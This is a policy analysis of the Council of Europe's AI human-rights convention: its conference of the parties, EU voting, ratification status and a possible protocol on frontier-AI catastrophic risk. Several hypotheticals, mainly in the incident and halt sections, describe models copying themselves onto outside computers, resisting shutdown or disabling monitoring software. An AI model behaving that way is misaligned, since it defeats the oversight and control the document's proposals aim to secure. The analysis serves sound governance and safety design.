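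The ozone comparison fails mainly because dangerous AI models are harder to measure and replace than ozone-depleting chemicals. Governments could count tonnes of a chemical. They can also count the computing power used to train a model, but that is only a rough guide to how dangerous the model is. Chemical companies could sell substitutes, while an AI developer has no safer product that does the same work.

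An AI protocol that needed only five ratifications could enter into force among five countries with no frontier developer and change almost nothing. Several of the first states to join the terrorism protocol were small, but that did not matter much because a fighter can come from or pass through any country. The Montreal Protocol required at least 11 ratifications from countries that together accounted for two thirds of the world's use of the chemicals it controlled. A similar rule for AI, perhaps measured by computing power, would keep the protocol from taking effect without the countries that matter most, but it would also let the United States block the protocol.

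## What could the conference of the parties do?

The conference of the parties could advise governments, compare their reports and circulate warnings, but it could not inspect a developer, test a model or order anyone to stop. Its recommendations are not binding, and the convention gives it no technical staff, emergency procedure or real sanctions. It could still do more than its short mandate suggests, because the parties to the cybercrime convention used a very similar mandate to build a system of reviews and guidance. Giving the conference a right to inspect developers would require a protocol. The parties must also agree how many votes the EU gets, and the EU wants 27.

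### Who takes part, and who can call a meeting?

Under Article 23 of the convention, the conference consists of representatives of the parties. A country that has signed but not ratified has no seat, so at present the United States, the UK, Canada and Japan would have no say. The conference can hold public hearings, where it could question frontier developers. PACE wanted the convention to give it and national parliaments a role in reviewing implementation, according to Ævarsdóttir, but the final text does not.

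The convention sets no timetable for meetings. Under Article 23(3), the Secretary General, who heads the Council of Europe's staff, must call a meeting "whenever necessary" and "in any case" if the Committee of Ministers or more than half of the parties ask for one. Paragraph 131 of the Council of Europe's explanatory report allows a meeting only on such a request. The treaty's wording should prevail, since "in any case" makes sense only if the Secretary General can also act without a request. After an AI incident, waiting for a majority of governments to ask could delay a meeting by days.

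Member states fund the conference through the Council of Europe's ordinary budget. Every other party pays a separate contribution, set by agreement with the Committee of Ministers. On this wording, the EU would pay too, on top of what its 27 member states already contribute. According to paragraph 134 of the explanatory report, a party may limit its payment to what its legislature has approved, so the US Congress could keep an American contribution very small.

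### What can it decide?

The conference can make "specific recommendations" on interpreting and applying the convention. Paragraph 132 of the explanatory report describes these as a joint opinion that parties should take into account in good faith. These recommendations could clear up several of the convention's ambiguities about frontier AI. For example, the conference could recommend that parties treat a model as "made available for use" once a company's own staff rely on it, or that testing under Article 16 include tests for dangerous capabilities.

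A recommendation like this could carry more legal weight than the drafters' comment suggests. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties requires anyone interpreting a treaty to take into account later agreements between the parties about its meaning. In a 2014 case about Japanese whaling, the International Court of Justice accepted that recommendations by the International Whaling Commission could help to interpret the whaling convention, but it refused to treat resolutions that Japan had not supported as such agreements. A recommendation on internal use would therefore need support from every party, including the countries where the developers are based, to have much force. The conference also could not use a recommendation to rewrite the Framework Convention, for instance by bringing national defence back into scope.

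The conference can help parties settle disputes under Article 29, but only if every party to the dispute agrees to involve it. Suppose Norway complained that Canada was ignoring a dangerous model at a Canadian company. Canada could refuse to discuss the matter in the conference, though it would still have to seek a settlement by some other peaceful means.

The closest thing to a sanction is in Article 23(8), which allows the conference to restrict the participation of a party that has lost its Council of Europe membership over serious violations of human rights or the rule of law. Parties from outside the organisation can face similar measures if the Committee of Ministers breaks off relations with them on similar grounds. Neither rule would apply to a government for failing to supervise a frontier developer alone.

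### What must governments report and oversee?

Each party must report to the conference within two years of joining, and "periodically" after that, on how it applies the convention to public authorities and deals with private companies. The conference decides the format of these reports, which may be its most useful power. It could use the format to ask every government which frontier developers it hosts, what tests it requires of them and which serious incidents it knows about.

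PACE called on the conference to conduct a "proper review" of how parties deal with companies. It hoped that peer pressure would, over time, persuade governments that had chosen looser measures to tighten them. That could work if the parties' answers are public and specific enough to compare. Ukraine's vague declaration on private actors shows how little a government may offer when nobody asks a precise question. The reports would also come slowly. If the convention received its fifth ratification in January 2027, it would enter into force that May, and the first reports would not be due until spring 2029.

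National bodies supervise compliance between reports. Article 26 requires each party to have at least one such body, which must be independent and impartial and have the "necessary powers, expertise and resources". Governments can give this job to an existing regulator, or to a unit inside a ministry if it is independent enough of the people it supervises. The European Commission will monitor implementation at EU level, according to its *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2025)265* (2025).

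Although the final text of Article 26 mentions neither of the powers PACE proposed, to investigate and to act on complaints, a government would struggle to argue that a body with no right to demand information had the "necessary powers". However, the body oversees the convention's obligations only "as given effect by the Parties". If a government relies on a voluntary code for frontier developers, its oversight body may have little to enforce.

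### What would happen after an incident?

Suppose the UK and Norway have both ratified the convention, and a British government institute finds that a frontier model has copied itself onto computers outside the company that built it. Article 25(2) requires parties to exchange, "as appropriate", useful information about AI's significant effects on human rights, including risks that have arisen in research. The convention's research exemption does not limit this duty, so the UK should warn Norway even if the model is still in training. Late in the talks, the negotiators added risks "in relation to the private sector" to the article, which had mentioned only research.

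The duty has large gaps, though. The convention sets no deadline for the warning and names no office to receive it. If an intelligence service had found the problem in its own copy of the model, the UK could rely on the security exemption and tell nobody. If only the company knew, Article 25 would not require it to inform the government.

Norway could ask the Secretary General to convene the conference, but the convention has no procedure for urgent decisions. The conference would have no experts of its own to examine the model and no right to send any. Even if its members agreed that the company should shut the model down, they could only recommend that the British government act.

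To prepare for such a case, the conference could recommend that each party name a contact point for urgent warnings, and that parties also warn countries outside the convention, as Article 25(2) encourages. Under Article 23(6), it could propose that the Committee of Ministers create a standing panel of people who test frontier models. The panel could study incidents that governments reported and advise on which tests are worth requiring. But it could examine a model only if the developer or a government gave it access. Parties outside the Council of Europe would also have no vote in the Committee on whether to create the panel.

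### How would the EU's vote be counted?

The convention does not say how many votes each party has, which leaves the question to the conference's rules of procedure. A late draft from the Council of Europe (2023) would have given the EU one vote for each of its member states that was also a party, as long as those states did not vote themselves. But the EU is joining without its member states, on the grounds that the convention overlaps so heavily with the AI Act that only the Union has the power to conclude it. Read literally, the draft formula would have given the EU no votes.

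The EU will aim for 27 votes, according to the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (2026). (This Council represents the EU's governments and is not part of the Council of Europe.) If the EU does not get them, the Commission should propose that member states join the convention alongside it. France insisted on this fallback when the EU decided to sign in August 2024, while the Commission promised only to consider other options, according to statements in the same Council's *End of Written Procedure* (2024). The Commission had accepted the French position by June 2025, when it proposed ratification.

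The parties must adopt the rules by consensus within twelve months of the convention's entry into force. Consensus means no party maintains an objection, so any party could block rules that gave the EU 27 votes, and the EU could block rules that gave it only one. The convention has no provision for a missed deadline.

Other governments have reason to be wary. If the convention started with five parties and the other four had one vote each, the EU would hold 27 of 31 votes and could pass almost anything alone. If all 19 Council of Europe members outside the EU joined, along with the 11 other countries that negotiated the text, the EU would hold 27 of 57. It could then block any decision that needed a two-thirds majority but could not pass one alone. Bosnia and Herzegovina, the only country to have ratified so far, hopes to join the EU and seems unlikely to object. The UK and Japan might object,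 so they have a reason to ratify before the parties settle the rules.

The EU's internal procedures may matter more for catastrophic risk than its number of votes. The Commission would speak for the Union, with one representative from each member state in its delegation, and must involve the Council in forming any position, which would be slow in an emergency. The Council has also told the Commission not to discuss AI activities related to national security in the conference, so if an intelligence service's model caused concern, the Commission could not discuss it on the EU's behalf.

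### Which existing bodies could serve as models?

The Cybercrime Convention Committee, or T-CY, shows what governments can build without a new treaty. The cybercrime convention provides only that the parties should consult periodically on its use, exchange information and consider additions to it, which is close to the mandate in Article 23 of the AI convention. The committee has interpreted its mandate broadly. Under the Council of Europe's *T-CY Rules of Procedure* (2026), it reviews how parties apply particular articles, issues guidance notes on what the convention means, and can prepare draft protocols. By September 2025, it had carried out four rounds of reviews and adopted 14 guidance notes, according to the Council of Europe's *T-CY Workplan* (2025).

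The Group of Experts on Action against Trafficking in Human Beings (GRETA), created by the Council of Europe's 2005 convention against trafficking, is more independent. Its members serve as individuals rather than as representatives of their governments. A separate committee of the parties elects them and can make recommendations based on their findings.

| | T-CY (cybercrime) | GRETA (trafficking) |
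|---|---|---|
| Members | A delegation from each party | 10 to 15 independent experts |
| Main evidence | Governments' answers to a questionnaire | Questionnaires, civil society and country visits |
| Who approves a review | The parties, unanimously, with no vote for a state on issues concerning itself | The experts |
| Follow-up | The committee checks progress within 18 months | The committee of the parties can set a deadline for the government to report back |
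| Power to inspect companies | None | None |

The AI conference could copy most of the T-CY's methods in its own rules of procedure. For example, it could review how parties apply Article 16 to frontier models and publish guidance on testing them. The reviews would be only as good as the governments' answers, and one ally of the country under review could block a critical report. Funding would also be a problem, because the T-CY relies partly on voluntary contributions and expects to need more as its membership grows. The T-CY's voting rule would be hard to transfer too, because it gives each party one vote and the EU, which has not joined the cybercrime convention, is only an observer there.

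GRETA is the better model for judging whether a government supervises its developers properly. Its experts can publish findings that the government dislikes and hear from outsiders, who for AI could include researchers and company staff. The Council of Europe uses a similar group, GREVIO, for its convention on violence against women. GREVIO published an evaluation of Ukraine in September 2026 despite the war, according to the Council of Europe's *Ukraine* (2026). But the AI conference could not oblige governments to accept visits by writing them into its rules. A protocol would have to create that duty, as the trafficking convention did.

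Neither body is built for emergencies. GRETA used its urgent procedure to visit Italy in September 2016 but did not publish its report until the following January. An AI agent, by contrast, could copy itself across many computers in hours. The cybercrime convention comes closer to what is needed, because it requires each party to keep a contact point available 24 hours a day, and the T-CY reviews how these contact points work. A protocol could adopt that rule almost unchanged, as long as the people staffing the contact points understood frontier models.

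The best precedent for inspection within the Council of Europe is its committee for the prevention of torture. A 1987 convention lets the committee visit any place where a public authority holds people against their will, and interview them in private. Its reports stay confidential unless the government agrees to publish them, but the committee can make a public statement if the government refuses to cooperate. Governments can ask the committee to postpone a visit on grounds such as national defence, but only in exceptional circumstances.

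Something similar could work for frontier developers, which would want to protect their trade secrets and prevent theft of their models. A protocol could let a small team examine a model on the company's premises and report confidentially to the government. However, companies would probably resist more strongly than prisons do, and testing a model takes much longer than inspecting a cell. The team's independence would also be hard to protect, because many people with the right skills work for the developers or hope to.

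## Which states can join, and which have?

All 46 Council of Europe members, the EU and 11 other countries can sign the convention at any time. Any other country, including China, needs an invitation, which a single party could block. By late November 2026, 20 countries and the EU had signed, but only the EU and Bosnia and Herzegovina had ratified. The convention needs three more ratifications and cannot enter into force before April 2027. The United States has signed but seems very unlikely to ratify under President Trump. A protocol would therefore probably start without the United States and China, where companies build most frontier models.

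### Who can sign, and who needs an invitation?

Article 30 of the Council of Europe convention opens it for signature to the organisation's members, the EU and the non-member states that helped negotiate it. Five of those 11 non-members have signed: Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay. The other six, including Australia, face no deadline for signing and could still join without anyone's permission.

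Article 31 covers all other states, including India, Brazil, Singapore and South Korea, which has its own AI developers but took no part in the talks. These states can be invited to join only after the convention is in force. The Committee of Ministers must consult the parties and get the consent of all of them, including any from outside the Council of Europe. The Committee must also approve the invitation by its usual two-thirds majority, with every party that has a seat there voting in favour. The EU has no seat on the Committee, but as a party it could still refuse its consent.

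The cybercrime convention has a very similar rule on who can join, yet it has attracted members from every inhabited continent. According to the Council of Europe, Kazakhstan, which few observers would call a democracy, joined that treaty in October 2026 and the organisation's treaty on mutual assistance in criminal matters in November. But governments have an interest in getting foreign police to help them catch criminals, and they may be more reluctant to join a treaty built around human rights.

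Joining would be easiest early on. If the convention started with five parties, an applicant would need the consent of only those five, and each later ratification would add another possible veto.

### How many have joined?

The Dutch government's treaty database lists 21 signatories to the Council of Europe convention, including the EU. Ten signed on the first day, in September 2024. Albania signed most recently, in June 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026).

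| Group | Eligible to sign | Signed | Ratified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe members in the EU | 27 | 0 | 0 |
| Other Council of Europe members | 19 | 15 | 1 |
| The EU itself | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Non-members that took part in the talks | 11 | 5 | 0 |
| Total | 58 | 21 | 2 |

Some websites wrongly report that the convention is already in force. In an August 2025 update to *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*, Werner (2024) announced that enough countries, including the UK, France and Norway, had ratified the convention for it to take effect that November. None of the three has ratified, and France has not signed. The Council of Europe may add to the confusion by listing the EU under "Parties" on its website. The EU has agreed to be bound, but the treaty will not bind it until enough others have ratified.

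### Why have no EU countries signed?

The convention allows France and Germany to sign, but under EU law only the Union may conclude an international agreement that could affect its common rules or alter their scope. The European Commission argues that the convention is such an agreement because the AI Act already covers most of the same subjects. The two texts define AI systems in the same way, apply to both public bodies and companies, and have similar exclusions for security, defence and research.

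In March 2026, the European Parliament voted 455 to 101, with 74 abstentions, to consent to the EU joining the Council of Europe convention. The EU ratified it on 15 May at a ministerial meeting in Chișinău, Moldova (Council of Europe, 2026).

The Commission's argument is fairly strong for the convention. It is probably weakest for Article 5, on protecting democratic institutions and public debate, because the AI Act covers this only in part. But the Commission can also point to EU laws on online platforms and political advertising.

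The argument might not apply to a protocol on catastrophic risk. Rules on testing models before companies sell them would overlap with the AI Act, so the Union could probably accept them without its member states. Rules on an intelligence service's models would fall outside the Act, because the EU treaties leave national security to the member states. If a protocol contained both, the Union and its members would probably have to join together, which can be very slow. The EU and its members signed a trade agreement with Canada in 2016, and several national parliaments had still not approved it nine years later.

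If the protocol admitted only parties to the convention, as the cloning protocol did with its parent treaty, none of the 27 EU countries would qualify. The drafters could solve this by letting any EU country join the protocol once the EU was a party to the convention.

### When could the convention enter into force?

Five signatories must ratify, and at least three of them must be members of the Council of Europe. The EU's ratification counts towards the five but not the three, because the EU is not a member. Bosnia and Herzegovina's counts towards both. Three more ratifications are needed, at least two of them from member states.

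While the EU countries stay out, those two must come from the other 18 members. Fourteen of these have signed, while Azerbaijan, Monaco, Serbia and Türkiye have not. The third could also come from a non-member such as Japan or Uruguay. The Commission's fallback is to let EU countries join if the Union does not get its 27 votes. This would not help the convention reach its threshold, because the parties settle the voting rules only after it is in force.

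The convention takes effect on the first day of the month after three months have passed since the fifth ratification. The earliest possible date is 1 April 2027, if three more countries ratify by 31 December 2026. This is unlikely, since the Council of Europe's list for November shows no new ratification. The Committee of Ministers could not invite countries such as South Korea to join before that date.

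Bosnia and Herzegovina ratified the convention less than 11 months after signing it, so a willing government can move fairly quickly. It ratified two other Council of Europe treaties on the same day, on organ trafficking and the protection of lawyers. Its decision may reflect a general effort to catch up on the organisation's treaties more than any view about AI.

Small countries could easily supply the remaining ratifications. If Albania, Moldova and Montenegro were next, the convention would enter into force without the UK, Japan or any other country outside the EU that has a significant AI industry. The conference of the parties could then start, but the convention would gain very little influence over frontier developers.

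### How close are the larger signatories?

None of the larger signatories outside the EU has ratified. The UK matters most among the European ones because it is home to Google DeepMind and the AI Security Institute. When it signed, its government promised that ratification would strengthen existing laws. In June 2026 Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, asked ministers in the House of Lords when the UK would ratify, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*.

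British procedure makes ratification fairly easy. The government must put a treaty before Parliament for 21 sitting days and can normally ratify if neither house objects. The state of British law may be a bigger problem. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), the Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, found that the rules were "patchy and confused" and that no single body coordinated the many regulators involved. The UK could probably ratify without a new regulator, since the convention lets a country divide oversight among several bodies, but the committee's findings would make the UK's existing arrangements harder to defend.

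Switzerland has the clearest timetable. In February 2025 its government decided to ratify the convention and ordered a draft of the necessary legal changes by the end of 2026. The draft must then go through public consultation and parliament, and opponents could try to force a referendum. Ratification before 2028 therefore seems unlikely.

Norway's government published a draft law in June 2025 to implement the EU's AI Act. The law would cover much of what the convention requires, so once Norway has such a law, it should have little left to do before ratifying.

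Ukraine stated when it signed that the convention will not apply to areas under Russian occupation until Ukraine has regained full control of them. This is reasonable, because Ukraine cannot inspect a data centre behind Russian lines. Ukraine is also a candidate for EU membership and would have to adopt the AI Act before joining, but the war makes any timetable uncertain.

Japan could probably ratify with few changes to its law. Its AI law of May 2025 relies on companies to cooperate and sets no penalties for them, and the convention accepts voluntary measures for the private sector. Japan has also shown that it will ratify a Council of Europe treaty when larger signatories have not, as it did with the electronic evidence protocol.

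Canada has less law to build on. Its main AI bill lapsed in January 2025, when the prime minister suspended Parliament. Canada signed the convention a month later. Since 2023 it has had a voluntary code for developers of generative AI, which might be enough for the convention but would fall well short of what a serious protocol on frontier models would require.

### Will the United States ratify?

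The Biden administration signed the convention in September 2024, and the United States has not withdrawn its signature. Under customary international law, a country that has signed a treaty must not defeat the treaty's purpose while it decides whether to ratify. This duty is weak, and the United States could end it by announcing that it does not intend to join.

The Trump administration has been hostile to binding international rules on AI. In February 2025 it refused to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit, on the same day that Canada and Japan signed the convention. That September, a senior White House official told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. In January 2026 Trump ordered the government to leave dozens of international organisations, including the Venice Commission, the Council of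 Europe's advisory body on constitutional law. The administration is therefore unlikely to ask the Senate to approve a Council of Europe treaty.

The Trump administration has preferred voluntary agreements with companies. On 29 September 2026 Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using "Super Intelligence" to mean AI of every kind. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have since agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The first minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

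The accord gives the administration a reason to think it does not need the convention. But the accord would make ratification easier for a later president, who could present it as one of the "other appropriate measures" that the convention permits for private companies. In some respects the accord is more useful than the convention, because it names the developers and sets dates. However, the companies can leave it, and foreign governments have no right to complain if they do or if the auditors find something alarming.

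A future president might take a different view, but ratification would still take time. Formal approval of a treaty requires a two-thirds vote in the Senate. The United States signed the cybercrime convention in November 2001 and ratified it almost five years later, under an administration that supported it. A later president could also try to withdraw, because Article 35 of the AI convention lets any party leave with little more than three months' notice.

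The United States has sometimes joined a protocol without its parent treaty. It signed the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child in 1995 and has never ratified it, but in 2002 it ratified two of that convention's protocols, on children in armed conflict and on the sale of children. The protocols expressly allowed this. If an AI protocol also allowed it, the United States could accept rules on dangerous models without taking on the convention's duties, such as those on complaints against automated welfare decisions. Given the administration's views, this option would change little now, but a later administration could use it.

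### Could China be invited?

China took no part in the talks, so it would need an invitation under Article 31. The parties could lawfully invite it if they all agreed, because Article 31 contains no test of values. The preamble refers to cooperation with "other States that share the same values", but a preamble does not create conditions that the articles leave out. It also refers to the need for a "globally applicable legal framework", which supports inviting states from outside the talks.

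The difficulty is political. Any party that wanted to refuse consent could cite the "same values" phrase and the preamble's opposition to the use of AI for repression, including through arbitrary surveillance and censorship, which many governments accuse China of practising. The UK, Japan or even Bosnia and Herzegovina could refuse alone, so unanimous consent is hard to imagine.

China has joined a Council of Europe treaty before. In 2013 it signed the convention on mutual assistance in tax matters, which the organisation runs jointly with the OECD, and it later ratified it. New members of that treaty also need the existing parties' agreement. But the tax convention mostly helps governments exchange information about taxpayers, while the AI convention would require China to give people remedies when AI systems violate their human rights. China signed the main UN treaty on civil and political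 rights in 1998 but has not ratified it.

China might not want an invitation anyway. It had no part in writing the text, has no vote in the Council of Europe, and has generally preferred to discuss AI governance at the United Nations.

Chinese membership would also have a drawback for the other parties. Every party can block amendments and later invitations, so China could too. A protocol open to countries outside the convention would avoid this problem. China could accept narrow duties, such as warning other governments about a model that had escaped its developer's control, without joining the convention. Even governments that distrust China because of its human rights record have good reason to want that warning.

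### What could a protocol achieve without either?

A protocol that bound the EU, the UK, Japan and Canada could still affect American and Chinese developers by making safety tests a condition of selling models in those markets. Developers have an incentive to design one testing process for all their large markets, so some of the benefits would probably reach people elsewhere.

The parties would also have authority over what foreign companies did on their territory. In 2025 American companies announced plans for large AI data centres in Norway and the UK. If a company trained or ran a dangerous model in one of them, the host government could inspect the company or order it to stop. The company could move the work elsewhere, but data centres cost billions and take years to build, so it could not move all of its computing power quickly.

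Some parties would also have influence over the supply of chips. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Japanese companies supply other essential equipment and materials. The parties could in principle block supplies to chipmakers whose customers ignored basic safety rules. But this would harm the parties' own companies and invite retaliation from the United States or China, so they would probably do it only if the danger were obvious.

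The less dramatic benefits are more certain. Even without American or Chinese consent, the parties could agree on how to warn one another, pool the work of their testing institutes, and prepare hospitals, power grids and computer networks for an AI disaster that begins abroad.

The case against such a protocol is that it would cover only the few frontier developers in the parties' territory. A model that escaped human control in California or Hangzhou would endanger people in Paris even if France had excellent laws. Strict duties might lead those developers to move their riskiest work to the United States. Governments might also mistake a new treaty for a solution and put less effort into reaching an agreement with the countries that matter most.

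The 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines offers some support to both sides. The United States, China and Russia never joined, but more than 160 countries did, and the legal trade in mines almost disappeared. But Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave in 2025 because they feared Russia, which had remained free to use mines. Countries in an AI protocol could face similar pressure to leave if they believed its limits were causing them to fall behind a dangerous rival.

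This pressure would be strongest on a protocol that required its parties to give up capabilities, such as by stopping work on more powerful models. Few likely members besides the UK have a leading developer to restrain, so most would give up little at first, but such a ban would also achieve little without the United States and China. By contrast, a country benefits from testing, incident warnings and emergency planning even when its rivals stay out. A protocol without the two main AI powers could reasonably begin with those measures, but it could not promise to prevent a catastrophe.

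## What would the protocol need to say?

A useful protocol would have to define the models it covers, apply while a company is still training them, and require outside tests and quick warnings to other governments. It would also need its own withdrawal rule, because a country can leave the convention on little more than three months' notice. A modest protocol on assessment and notification could fit the convention with a few overrides, but it would not stop a company from using a dangerous model. Binding limits could, but a protocol that included them would conflict with almost every exclusion in the convention, and few governments seem ready to ratify one.

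### What have others proposed?

A protocol could borrow from several stand-alone treaties that researchers have designed for dangerous AI. Miotti (2023) drafted an early one in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*. It would have banned models trained with more than a fixed number of computing operations. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) sets out in full the Existential Risk Observatory's proposal for a conditional treaty, which would let developers keep building large models unless public testers judged the risk unacceptable.

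The strictest text is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit. It would halt progress towards AI that is much more capable than people at every mental task. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) mainly covers when such limits should end and how a country could leave.

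| Design | Oversight starts at (training operations) | Ban or halt | Notice to leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti | 10²¹ | Ban above 10²⁴ | 6 months, with reasons |
| Scholefield and colleagues | AI safety institutes decide | Pause if the risk is unacceptable | Not specified |
| Scher and colleagues | 10²² | Ban on training above 10²⁴ | 12 months, and the country gives up its large chip clusters |
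| Finke | Assumes a limit on training | Limit for 5 years, then agreed conditions for relaxing it | 4 months, after extraordinary events |

The last three designs assume or require that the United States and China take part. A protocol would probably start without either country, so its drafters could not simply copy the limits.

### Which models should it cover?

Computing power is the easiest test to apply. A developer knows roughly how much a model will need before training starts, and a government can check the figure against chip purchases and data centre records. Scholefield and colleagues regard computing power as a first filter for finding models that might be dangerous. But the treaty proposals they reviewed set the threshold anywhere from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a ten-thousandfold range.

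A low compute threshold can cover models that are already public. Miotti's draft would have banned the development, possession and use of models trained with more than 10²⁴ operations. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that anyone can download, took about four times that many by Scher and colleagues' estimate. Scher and colleagues' text bans only new training at this scale and leaves existing models in use.

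Any fixed number would also go out of date. Scher and colleagues cite research suggesting that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, if governments wrote the AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ operations into a protocol that took four years to enter into force, developers could by then use about 1.2 × 10²³ operations, an eightieth of the limit, to build a model that would have needed 10²⁵ when the protocol was written.

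Finke suggests restricting capabilities instead, such as a model's ability to copy itself without help or to carry out serious cyberattacks. This is closer to what governments fear. However, nobody has yet defined these capabilities in a way that a determined developer could not get around, and a test can find them only once a model exists.

The protocol could use computing power to determine which developers had to register and test results to determine which models faced stricter duties. An annex would contain the thresholds and the list of capabilities, and the parties could add narrow systems to it, such as biological design tools. The Council of Europe's 1989 convention against doping in sport works similarly. A group representing the parties approves changes to the list of banned substances, and the new list takes effect without another round of ratification.

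The annex would need its own amendment rule, because amendments under Article 28 of the AI convention require every party's acceptance. Only parties to the protocol should vote, since the convention's conference of the parties would include countries that had not accepted the protocol. Scholefield and colleagues would let AI safety institutes set and revise the threshold. That would be quick, but few governments would let foreign testers change their legal duties. As a reasonable compromise, the institutes could propose changes that would take effect after 60 days unless a third of the parties objected.

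### When should the duties begin?

A company's internal models can be riskier than the ones it sells. Kwon and Casper (2026) point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that staff sometimes use versions trained to comply with any request. Staff may also let a model change experimental code or start training runs, which no customer could do.

New laws in California and New York require large developers to review their risk assessments before they use a frontier model "extensively internally", but neither law defines how much use is extensive. Kwon and Casper suggest considering whether the company relies on the model's work, whether the model can reach sensitive systems, and whether it runs with reduced safeguards. A regulator would have to depend on the company for most of this information. Their alternative is a limit on the total computing power a company may use to run a model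 before it must comply, which is easier to check but only loosely related to danger.

A protocol could use both, with the computing limit as a backstop. It would also have to say that the convention's research exemption, and the choice it gives parties over measures for private companies, do not apply to these duties.

The developer should then assess the model at three points:

1. Before training, there is no model to test, so the developer would assess its plan. It would estimate the model's abilities from smaller versions and explain how it will prevent theft and stop the training run if necessary.
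2. Before internal use, it would test for dangerous abilities and check that staff can shut the model down, with the same tools and access that the model will have at work.
3. Before release, it would test what outsiders could do with the model, including after they had tried to remove its safeguards.

The protocol would drop the words "where appropriate" from the testing duty in Article 16 of the convention and count a company's own staff as users.

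Changes after the first assessment are harder to deal with. Kwon and Casper describe a system that a company assesses in January and then retrains and connects to new tools every day in February. By March it may be far more capable, although each change looked too small to report. The protocol could prevent this by requiring the company to compare the current model with the last version it assessed rather than the previous day's version.

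### Who would check the developer?

New York's law requires large developers to file a statement and renew it every two years, but the statement identifies only the companies. A protocol should also require them to register each covered model, including those they do not plan to release, because a regulator cannot ask for test results on a model it does not know exists.

California and New York also require developers to submit confidential quarterly summaries of the risks from internal use. Kwon and Casper criticise these because regulators receive no underlying data and cannot check what the company tells them. In the EU, developers prepare detailed reports on models they put on the market, but for purely internal models the regulator mainly sees a general description of the company's safety process. The protocol should give national authorities the test results themselves.

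Scholefield and colleagues want public institutes to test models during development, with access to the models' inner workings. Accredited private firms could audit security and management, areas in which other dangerous industries have more experience. Most countries lack such an institute, and an institute may be able to run the most sensitive tests only on models built in its own country. Parties would therefore have to rely on one another's results. If Norway were to accept a British test, the protocol would need to specify what the British report must contain.

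But outside testing has limits. In 2024 the UK's institute warned that its evaluations could not certify a system as safe. A worrying result does not prove danger, because a model that answers hard biology questions may still be unable to help a novice make a weapon. Testers also cannot always be sure that a model performed as well as it could, so a reassuring result may be unreliable.

Company staff may know things that the tests miss. All the designs with detailed enforcement provisions rely partly on whistleblowers, and Scher and colleagues would also offer whistleblowers asylum and cancel confidentiality agreements that stop people from reporting violations. The convention's basis in human rights would help here. In *Halet v. Luxembourg* (2023), the Strasbourg court found that Luxembourg had violated an accounting firm employee's freedom of expression by fining him for leaking tax documents.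 A clause protecting AI researchers who report a dangerous model would build on that judgment.

### What must governments tell one another?

California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and New York gives them 72 hours. Both shorten the deadline to 24 hours when there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's deadlines suit a protocol better, because an escaped model can spread a long way in two weeks.

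These laws cover only the report from the company to its regulator. The protocol would also need a deadline for warning other governments, since Article 25(2) of the convention requires them to share information only "as appropriate". One day would be reasonable. The warning should describe what the model did, whether it is still active and where copies might be, but leave out details that would help someone repeat an attack. Attempts that the company blocked should also trigger a warning, because other developers can learn from them what to look for before anyone is harmed.

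Nuclear safety offers a good precedent. In September 1986, five months after the Chernobyl disaster, governments adopted a convention that requires countries to notify others of accidents whose radiation could cross borders. It entered into force the next month. It does not require them to report accidents with nuclear weapons, but all five recognised nuclear powers said they would do so voluntarily. An AI protocol could similarly invite reports on military systems without trying to regulate those systems.

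Countries need to be able to act on a warning. Miotti's draft would have them prepare and regularly test emergency plans for stopping a training run or cutting off access to a model. It also included a hotline between national leaders. A protocol should add a way for countries to help each other. If a British model copied itself onto rented computers in Norway, the UK could ask Norway to preserve the records and have the hosting company shut the copies down. The cybercrime convention already allows urgent requests to preserve data, but not to disable an AI system. Scholefield and colleagues would also require cloud companies to verify their customers' identities, which would make the copies easier to trace.

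### When must work stop?

The clause on halting work is the most difficult. Scholefield and colleagues would make states pause a model's development if their institutes found the risk unacceptable. They want developers to convince the institutes that the model is safe enough. If the institutes applied this strictly, they might not pass any advanced model, because current tests cannot prove safety. If governments instead had to prove danger, they might do so too late.

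The parties could avoid part of this problem by agreeing in advance which findings would require a halt. These might include evidence that a model resists shutdown, copies itself without permission or disables the software that monitors it. The evaluators would still have to judge whether a result was real, but they would not have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe.

The clause would also have to define a halt. The company should stop using and training the model, secure every copy and keep the records of what happened. It should not have to delete the model, since researchers may need it to find the fault. The repair work could take place in one of the controlled AI testing environments that Article 13 of the convention encourages governments to set up. If the model runs services that customers depend on, the company may need a few hours to move them to another system.

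A halt could cost a company billions, so the company should be able to appeal the order in court. The order should stay in force during the appeal, because a model that is dangerous enough to stop is too dangerous to run during months of litigation. Governments could enforce these orders by fining the company or barring it from releasing other models. Kwon and Casper also mention personal liability for executives who knowingly misrepresent what an internal system can do.

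### How should countries join and leave?

Miotti's treaty would have entered into force after only two ratifications. A modest protocol could require five, including two from parties with public institutes able to test frontier models. A strong one could also require the ratifying parties to hold a minimum share of the world's AI computing power. That minimum would have to be well below 50%, because the United States probably has more than half and could otherwise block the protocol by not ratifying it.

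A protocol should allow no more reservations than the convention does. Article 32 lets a party choose which of its territories the convention covers. A protocol should cover data centres in all of a party's territories. Otherwise, a company could move a dangerous model to an overseas territory that its government had left out.

Article 35 of the Council of Europe convention lets a party withdraw at any time without giving a reason. Withdrawal takes effect at the start of the first month after three full months have passed, so the notice period is between three and four months. Treaties on dangerous technologies have similar notice periods. The treaties on biological weapons and nuclear non-proliferation require three months and the Chemical Weapons Convention requires 90 days, but all three also require a country to explain the extraordinary events that led it to leave.

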